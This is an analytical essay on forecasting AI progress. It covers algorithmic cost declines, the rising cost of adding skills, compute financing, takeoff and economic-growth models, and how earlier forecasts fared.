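Gundlach and colleagues try to isolate how much of the fall in cost comes from better algorithms. They use models with openly available weights because many companies can run them, so competition should keep margins low. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs for a fixed amount of performance fell 30% a year, or about 1.43-fold. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a fall of about 3.2-fold a year from algorithms. The same calculation gives 3.3-fold on AIME.

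On AIME, however, the cost fell 11.7-fold when they also included closed models. They attribute the difference to competition. If that is right, some of the decline can't continue for long, because companies can cut their profit margins only so far. But the intervals around these estimates overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives a lower rate. If its gains from better data (12-fold) and better models (3.7-fold) multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Its experiment used small models and left out RL, so it covered only part of the progress that the other estimates measure.

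Even a modest yearly gain matters a great deal if skill costs really do rise exponentially. Suppose each skill costs r times as much to add as the last, and the same money buys e times as much progress each year. A developer whose budget never grows can then afford

ln e / ln r

more skills each year than the year before. With e = 4, that is two more skills if each costs twice as much as the last, and 139 if each costs 1% more. An exponential fall in costs therefore turns an exponential rise in the price of skills into steady growth in the number a fixed budget can buy. This works only if algorithms reduce the whole cost of adding a skill, including the expert labor.

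### Better constants and better exponents

Ord objects that better algorithms only lower the constant in the scaling law. This objection applies to methods that save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Even with such a method, Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 means that each halving of the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

A higher exponent reduces the compute needed by a larger factor as models grow. If it rose from 0.05 to 0.06, halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.06), or about 104,000, times the compute. The compute needed would fall by a factor of about 10 for one halving, 100 for two and 1,000 for three.

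Some results suggest that researchers can improve the exponent as well as the constant. In 2022, Sorscher and colleagues beat power-law scaling by carefully selecting training examples, so the benefit grew with the amount of data. Shen and colleagues found that RL helps more after more pretraining, which is also a change in slope. But Sorscher's method requires a way to identify useful examples, and Shen's chess experiments were small. Neither result shows that commercial developers regularly improve the exponent. The better-supported case for continued progress is still that one-time savings compound.

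### Whether AI makes the next AI cheaper

AI could reduce the cost of finding these improvements by doing some of the research. Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI systems could do all of it while the hardware supply stayed fixed. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could then improve the software further. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last.

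A simple version of their argument shows which effect wins. Let r now stand for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. The next doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one. Because efficiency has doubled, the AI researchers also supply effort twice as fast, so the next doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. If r = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r = 1, the pace stays constant, and if r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into less than two years, so some limit outside the model would have to intervene.

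Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing past software progress with growth in the number of human researchers. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. However, researchers also had more and more computers for their experiments, which a count of people leaves out.

The result could change if we measured research effort in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year, while the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If research effort grew as fast as training compute and software efficiency grew fourfold a year, r would be ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86, and each doubling would take 12% longer than the last. If effort grew as fast as chip sales, r would be 1.5 and each doubling would take 21% less time. We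 don't know how much each input contributed, so past growth alone can't show whether automated research would accelerate.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a fixed supply of compute would limit experiments and that training each new model could take months. They think more efficient software would ease both limits by speeding up experiments and training runs. Even if they are right, their model describes research that no longer needs people. Epoch AI's newsletter said in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research, but that it "will claim otherwise". At the time, OpenAI's agents succeeded on about 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its researchers gave them.

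Partial automation may already be speeding up AI progress. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is running at 1.9 times its earlier rate, which would be surprising if AI contributed nothing. But Anthropic's revenue also rose more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, so it had far more money for compute and staff. METR's estimate combines the effects of AI, compute and staff. Estimating AI's own contribution would require comparing teams with similar compute but different access to AI, or at least adjusting for the additional resources.

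### Who pays for the next increase

Total spending can rise even as the price per task falls, because customers buy more tasks and ask for harder ones. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how Anthropic's success left it short of servers, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be, so they risk losing customers by buying too little or losing money by buying too much.

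Spending on the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Chip performance per dollar grows about 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, so most of that growth comes from bigger budgets. If budgets stopped growing and everything else stayed the same, training compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

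So far, investors have been willing to fund spending far above current revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. The company's annualized revenue was then below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and about $15.2 billion for data centers.

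Broadcom supplies the chip systems and guarantees most of the debt on them. The main, guaranteed part of the debt pays 5.75% interest, and a smaller part without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Lenders of the smaller part are also repaid last, so the difference in rates overstates the value of the guarantee alone. Google backs the data-center leases similarly. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in compute.

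How heavy the debt is depends on how fast Anthropic grows. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years takes about $7 billion a year before interest. That was more than three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue when it announced the plan, but only about 15% of the $47 billion in annualized revenue it had reached by May 2026. Lenders bet on that growth, and so far they have been right. If revenue had stayed flat, Anthropic would have had little left for salaries and other expenses.

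Smaller companies may find it harder to borrow. An article in The Information introducing a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda calls capital the primary bottleneck in building data centers. It cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that they cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt. That figure is plausible, since Anthropic's deals come to roughly $45 billion. The article says total investment could approach $7 trillion, with demand for data centers projected to reach 156 gigawatts by 2030.

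Annual capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI. Even the estimated $660 billion for covering 99% of a million skills looks affordable by comparison, if developers could really buy skills at that price. But the industry may struggle to keep multiplying its spending for many more years. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, so spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year for the amount of compute sold to grow 2.5-fold. At that rate, spending would rise from $1 trillion to about $8 trillion in four years and $13 trillion in five, more than a tenth of current annual world output.

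Training runs have grown even faster than the supply of AI compute, which they can do for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so that share can still rise. But if training compute grows fivefold a year and the supply of new compute grows 2.5-fold, a training run's share of the new supply doubles every year. A share of 1% today would reach 100% in less than seven years.

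## What each view implies for forecasts

If AI companies can't multiply their budgets for much longer, forecasts depend on how much progress each further multiplication buys. A simple model makes the connection explicit. Let effective spending be a developer's budget times its efficiency, so that it doubles when the developer spends twice as much or needs half as much money for the same result. Suppose its running total, S, multiplies by a factor G every year:

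S = S₀ × G^t

Here S₀ is the starting amount and t is the number of years. How many skills this buys depends on how the cost rises.

### From spending to skills

Suppose developers add skills in equal blocks, say 100 at a time, and each block costs r times as much as the last. If the first block costs c, the total cost of n blocks is

c × (r^n − 1) / (r − 1)

After the first few blocks, this is roughly proportional to r^n. For the total cost to keep up with spending, r^n must multiply by G every year, so

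blocks added per year = ln G / ln r

Skills then grow linearly, even though spending grows exponentially.

Now suppose the total cost is a power of the number of skills, k × n^m for some constants k and m. Setting this equal to S gives n = (S/k)^(1/m), so every year the number of skills multiplies by

G^(1/m)

In this case skills grow exponentially too, but more slowly than spending if m is above 1.

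The table gives the results for both cases. It also shows how many years it would take to raise coverage by frequency from 90% to 99% in the earlier examples, calculated as the time effective spending takes to grow as much as the data requirement.

| Assumption about cost | Effective spending grows tenfold a year | Effective spending doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| Each block costs twice the last | 3.3 blocks added a year | 1 block added a year |
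| Total cost grows as the square of the number of skills | Skills multiply by 3.2 a year | Skills multiply by 1.4 a year |
| 99% coverage takes 100 times the data (a = 1) | 2 years | 7 years |
| 99% coverage takes 1,000 times the data (a = 0.5) | 3 years | 10 years |
| 99% coverage takes 10^11 times the data (a = 0.1) | 11 years | 37 years |

Tenfold growth is close to the recent 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute. Growth might be only twofold if budgets stopped growing and efficiency improved slowly, or if most of the cost were expert labor.

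These figures illustrate how sensitive forecasts are to their assumptions and aren't predictions. Nobody has measured *a* for paid work, and the bottom row assumes an endless list of skills. With a list of one million skills and the same *a*, the data requirement grows only 15-fold, which takes 14 months if growth is tenfold a year or four years if it is twofold. The 11-year figure also assumes that spending grows tenfold every year, which no economy could support for that long without enormous gains in efficiency. If growth fell to twofold a year after four years, the same increase would take 27 years.

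If a = 0.5 and spending grows tenfold each year, the number of skills multiplies by 4.6 every year, but each additional nine of coverage (going from 90% to 99%, for example) takes three years. The same developer's progress could therefore fit both the exponential view and the steady-gains view.

### Which milestones need the long tail

With a = 0.5, a milestone that requires 99.9% coverage comes six years after one that requires 90% if effective spending grows tenfold each year, and 20 years after if spending doubles each year. Forecasters who agree on everything else can therefore give dates decades apart if they choose different milestones.

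Automating AI research may need a fairly narrow set of skills, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results. A computer can check much of this work, and AI companies' own staff know how to do it. Replacing all remote workers also requires a lot of specialized knowledge, such as one county's property rules or one company's ordering system. People may not want an AI judge or priest however well it performs, so some jobs may stay human.

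In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. They gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do every task better than people by 2032, but the chance they gave for the automation of all jobs did not reach 50% until 2116. They may have expected people to prefer humans in some jobs, or they may not have thought carefully about how the two questions fit together.

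Some forecasters expect the narrow milestone to bring the wide one soon after. They think automated researchers would find a way for models to learn from as little data as people do, and rare skills would then cost little to add. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel finds this very implausible. He doubts that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that companies wouldn't bother teaching models to make a consultant's slides if they were about to automate AI research.

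The slides are weak evidence, because a company can sell slide-making now and spend the revenue on research. Patel's doubt about learning is more serious, but a system that learns poorly on the job can still be good at running experiments. OpenAI's agents already do some of its researchers' longer tasks.

### Davidson's gap in effective compute

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to get from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. He divided a distance by a speed:

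years = tenfold increases in effective compute still needed / tenfold increases gained per year

His best guess for the distance was four tenfold increases in effective compute, or 10,000 times as much, though he considered anything from one to eight plausible. His evidence was weak and conflicting. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, or about five tenfold increases in total. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested two. If the last tasks require training on month-long projects instead of ten-second tasks, the distance would be more than five tenfold increases.

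Davidson first estimated the speed by assuming that AI gave its developers no help. Effective compute then grew about threefold a year, and crossing the gap took eight years. In his full model, AI speeds up research and economic growth as it automates more tasks, which cut the time to five years. When he ran that model many times with different inputs, the median was three years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5.

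Effective compute has since grown faster than he assumed. At 12-fold a year, crossing his best-guess gap would take 3.7 years even without help from AI, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 7.4 years. If growth fell to twofold a year, it would take 13 years, with a range of 3 to 27. The forecast therefore depends about as much on the size of the gap as on the pace of growth.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson assumes that some finite amount of compute is enough for all tasks, including the long tail, and interpolates between that amount and the amount needed for 20% of them. He leaves out data and RL environments, which Millidge, Patel and Reed consider the main obstacle, so they could reject his forecast dates even if they accepted his calculations.

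### Tasks with and without a limit

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the computation a machine needs to perform a task. They assume a machine can do every task below a complexity threshold I, which grows exponentially at a rate g. The tail of increasingly complex tasks can either end or continue forever in their model.

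In their business-as-usual scenario, complexity has no upper limit and follows a power law:

unautomated share = I^(−λ)

A larger λ means a thinner tail. Because I grows exponentially, the unautomated share shrinks at the constant rate λg and never reaches zero. This has the same form as the coverage formula, with complexity in place of rarity. Korinek and Suh start with 39% of tasks unautomated and set λg at 1% a year, which gives economic growth of about 2% a year, close to that of advanced countries over the past century. When λg is 1%, the unautomated share takes 69 years to halve.

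That is very slow compared with the estimates from language models. Even with the lowest of those, a = 0.083, the uncovered share falls by about 16% a year if effective spending grows tenfold annually, or 5% if it doubles. Those estimates describe text prediction, so they can't prove the economists wrong. But anyone who accepts the economists' figure has to believe that the tail of paid work is far thicker than the tail of language, or that something other than computing will hold automation back.

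In the other scenarios, human work has a maximum complexity because human brains have limited computing power. The automated share then rises by the same number of percentage points every year until it reaches 100%, after 20 years in one scenario and five in the other. Ord's view of exponential inputs and steady gains is therefore compatible with full automation fairly soon, provided that the complexity of tasks has a limit and compute keeps growing. Korinek and Suh assumed these timelines based on a May 2023 remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away.

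Patel and Reed's expectations are probably closest to a mixed scenario, in which AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but an endless tail remains. Wages collapse at first because too many workers compete for too few tasks. They start growing again after about nine years, when businesses have built up enough equipment to make workers scarce.

### Weak links and economic growth

Even nearly complete coverage may not produce rapid economic growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper, assume that tasks are weak links: the economy needs all of them, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another. If AI performs some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changes, output multiplies by

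(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to the automated tasks, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They calculate that infinite productivity in a third of the economy would then raise output by only 18%, though the formula gives 19%. If AI automated 95% of tasks and could never do the other 5%, output would rise 3.6-fold, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

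Davidson estimated that automating half of all tasks would multiply GDP by two to eight, whereas Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a rise of 35%. He assumed that tasks substitute for one another more easily, with a σ of about 0.67, and he let displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which their formula does not allow. In his simplest example, where people do all the work at first, letting them move would multiply GDP by 2.7 even at a σ of 0.3. The 18% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that displaced workers don't move to other tasks.

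Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future let workers move and automation speed up research, but growth still accelerates slowly. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it's better read as an extreme case.

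The historical rate is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they call "heroic". They estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but this lower bound falls to 0.1 if the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers indicated.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to the weight that economists give to these bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks economic growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly from expecting automation earlier than Jones is willing to consider. If Jones is right,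 an economic boom depends on the long tail even more than replacing remote workers does, and slow growth over the next few years would be weak evidence of how capable AI has become.

### Current forecasts and what they assume

The AI Futures Project forecasts one of the narrowest milestones, the Automated Coder, which is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar change. The update gives the switch to METR's enlarged suite as one reason. A later update shortened the timelines slightly.

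The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. The dates it forecasts therefore depend on effective compute continuing to grow and on the time horizons measuring what a software engineer does, not on the cost of teaching a model to process insurance claims.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Its standard for human-level AI is much more demanding, because AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume it happens before 2100, which experts considered 80% likely. A single occupation in which AI still fell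 short could delay this milestone for years without delaying the Automated Coder.

Patel expects human-level AI in "the next decade or two", or roughly 2035 to 2045 counting from December 2025. He defines it as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. He thinks this requires models to learn on the job about as well as people do, which may take another 5 to 10 years of research. He expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. They may reach that revenue sooner, given how fast Anthropic's has grown.

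Ord forecasts an appreciable slowing in the pace of progress from 2027, rather than the arrival of a particular milestone. In February 2026, he thought companies could still increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He therefore expected little slowing in 2026, as Tremlett and Ord record. In the simple model, this means G stays high for a while and then falls.

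These forecasts mostly assume that developers will improve on today's methods. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, started instead from the fact that the human brain exists. By his estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations by age 30, and AI companies can already afford that much training compute. But they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution took at most 10^45 operations to find.

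Erdil assumed that the search for such an algorithm is equally likely to end at any order of magnitude between the computation people have already used, perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45. If cumulative computation grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cross three of those 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong, then added that the true figure should be significantly higher because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The estimate depends mostly on the upper limit he chose. Still, a better way of learning could make the current cost of adding skills irrelevant.

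### Forecasts that have already failed

Many forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress because they assumed that future AI would resemble the AI of their time. Erdil describes how the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts in 2012 how far their field had come in 20 years. Extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. In 2013, Frey and Osborne argued that computers could take over only tasks whose rules a programmer could write out, but language models now do many tasks that nobody could write rules for.

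Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started with the fifth of tasks that language models might affect, assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and multiplied by the likely savings. This calculation would be reasonable if AI never gained another skill. The ten years aren't over, so the estimate hasn't been proven wrong yet.

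More recent forecasts have also been too slow. Cotra's prediction for METR's time horizon looked much too low within two months. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python programs until 2025, but it probably already could. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2081. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey put the date at 2047, although the two surveys asked different questions. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

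Other forecasts have been too optimistic when they treated impressive performance as a sign that a system had nearly all the skills it needed. Elon Musk predicted fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025. Patel says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, and he concluded that jobs require more than he had realized.

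It's hard to say whether a forecast failed when its milestone is vague. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could be two or three years from seeming like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. He later wrote that AI might amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. A participant in one online debate accused him of moving the date, but another replied that talking like an educated person is much easier than doing original research. The reply seems fair, because an hour of conversation covers only a small part of what a researcher needs to do.

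The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the AI 2027 scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median date when the group began writing. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo did not expect even the Automated Coder until late 2029, and a few months later he moved that date earlier. Revisions of a year or more in a few months suggest that readers shouldn't take the exact dates very seriously.

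### Observations that would separate the views

Steady gains and accelerating capability would both lengthen time horizons while effective compute grows quickly, so time horizons alone can't show which is happening. A better measure is the number of times the horizon doubles per tenfold increase in effective compute. With the horizon doubling every four months and effective compute growing 12-fold a year, that number is now about 2.8. It would stay there if gains are steady, but should rise if longer tasks require fewer and fewer new skills, as the AI Futures Project argues.

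A slowdown in spending would be another test. If budgets stopped growing, the earlier figures for training compute and algorithms imply that effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3) instead of 15-fold (5 × 3). With steady gains from effective compute, the time horizon would then double about every seven months instead of every four. If it kept doubling every four months for a year or two, Ord would have overestimated the importance of scaling.

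Such a test should hold the cost of each task fixed, because higher spending on inference could keep horizons rising. Ord expected little slowing in 2026, so strong results from that year are consistent with his view. Strong results at constant cost in 2027 and 2028 would be evidence against it.

Rising skill costs should show up first in work that developers don't train for. Ord notes that RL mainly improves abilities that a computer can check and that companies care about, so benchmarks have become less representative of other abilities. Researchers could collect new tasks each year from small businesses, local governments and laboratories, and keep them private. If success on these tasks rose about as fast as success on benchmarks, developers wouldn't need to buy most skills separately. If the gap between the two kept widening, Millidge, Patel and Reed would have a much stronger case.

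AI companies' purchases of training environments would help interpret the result. If companies bought fewer environments for office software while their models kept improving at unfamiliar office work, learning would have become cheaper. If they kept buying more environments for each new kind of work, the current method would still depend on custom-built training.

The clearest test would come after AI automates most of AI research. If that leads to AI that can do most other work, as some expect, rare skills should become cheap to add within a few years, including skills that nobody had recorded or built a training environment for. Reed expects that models would still lack practice at most work.
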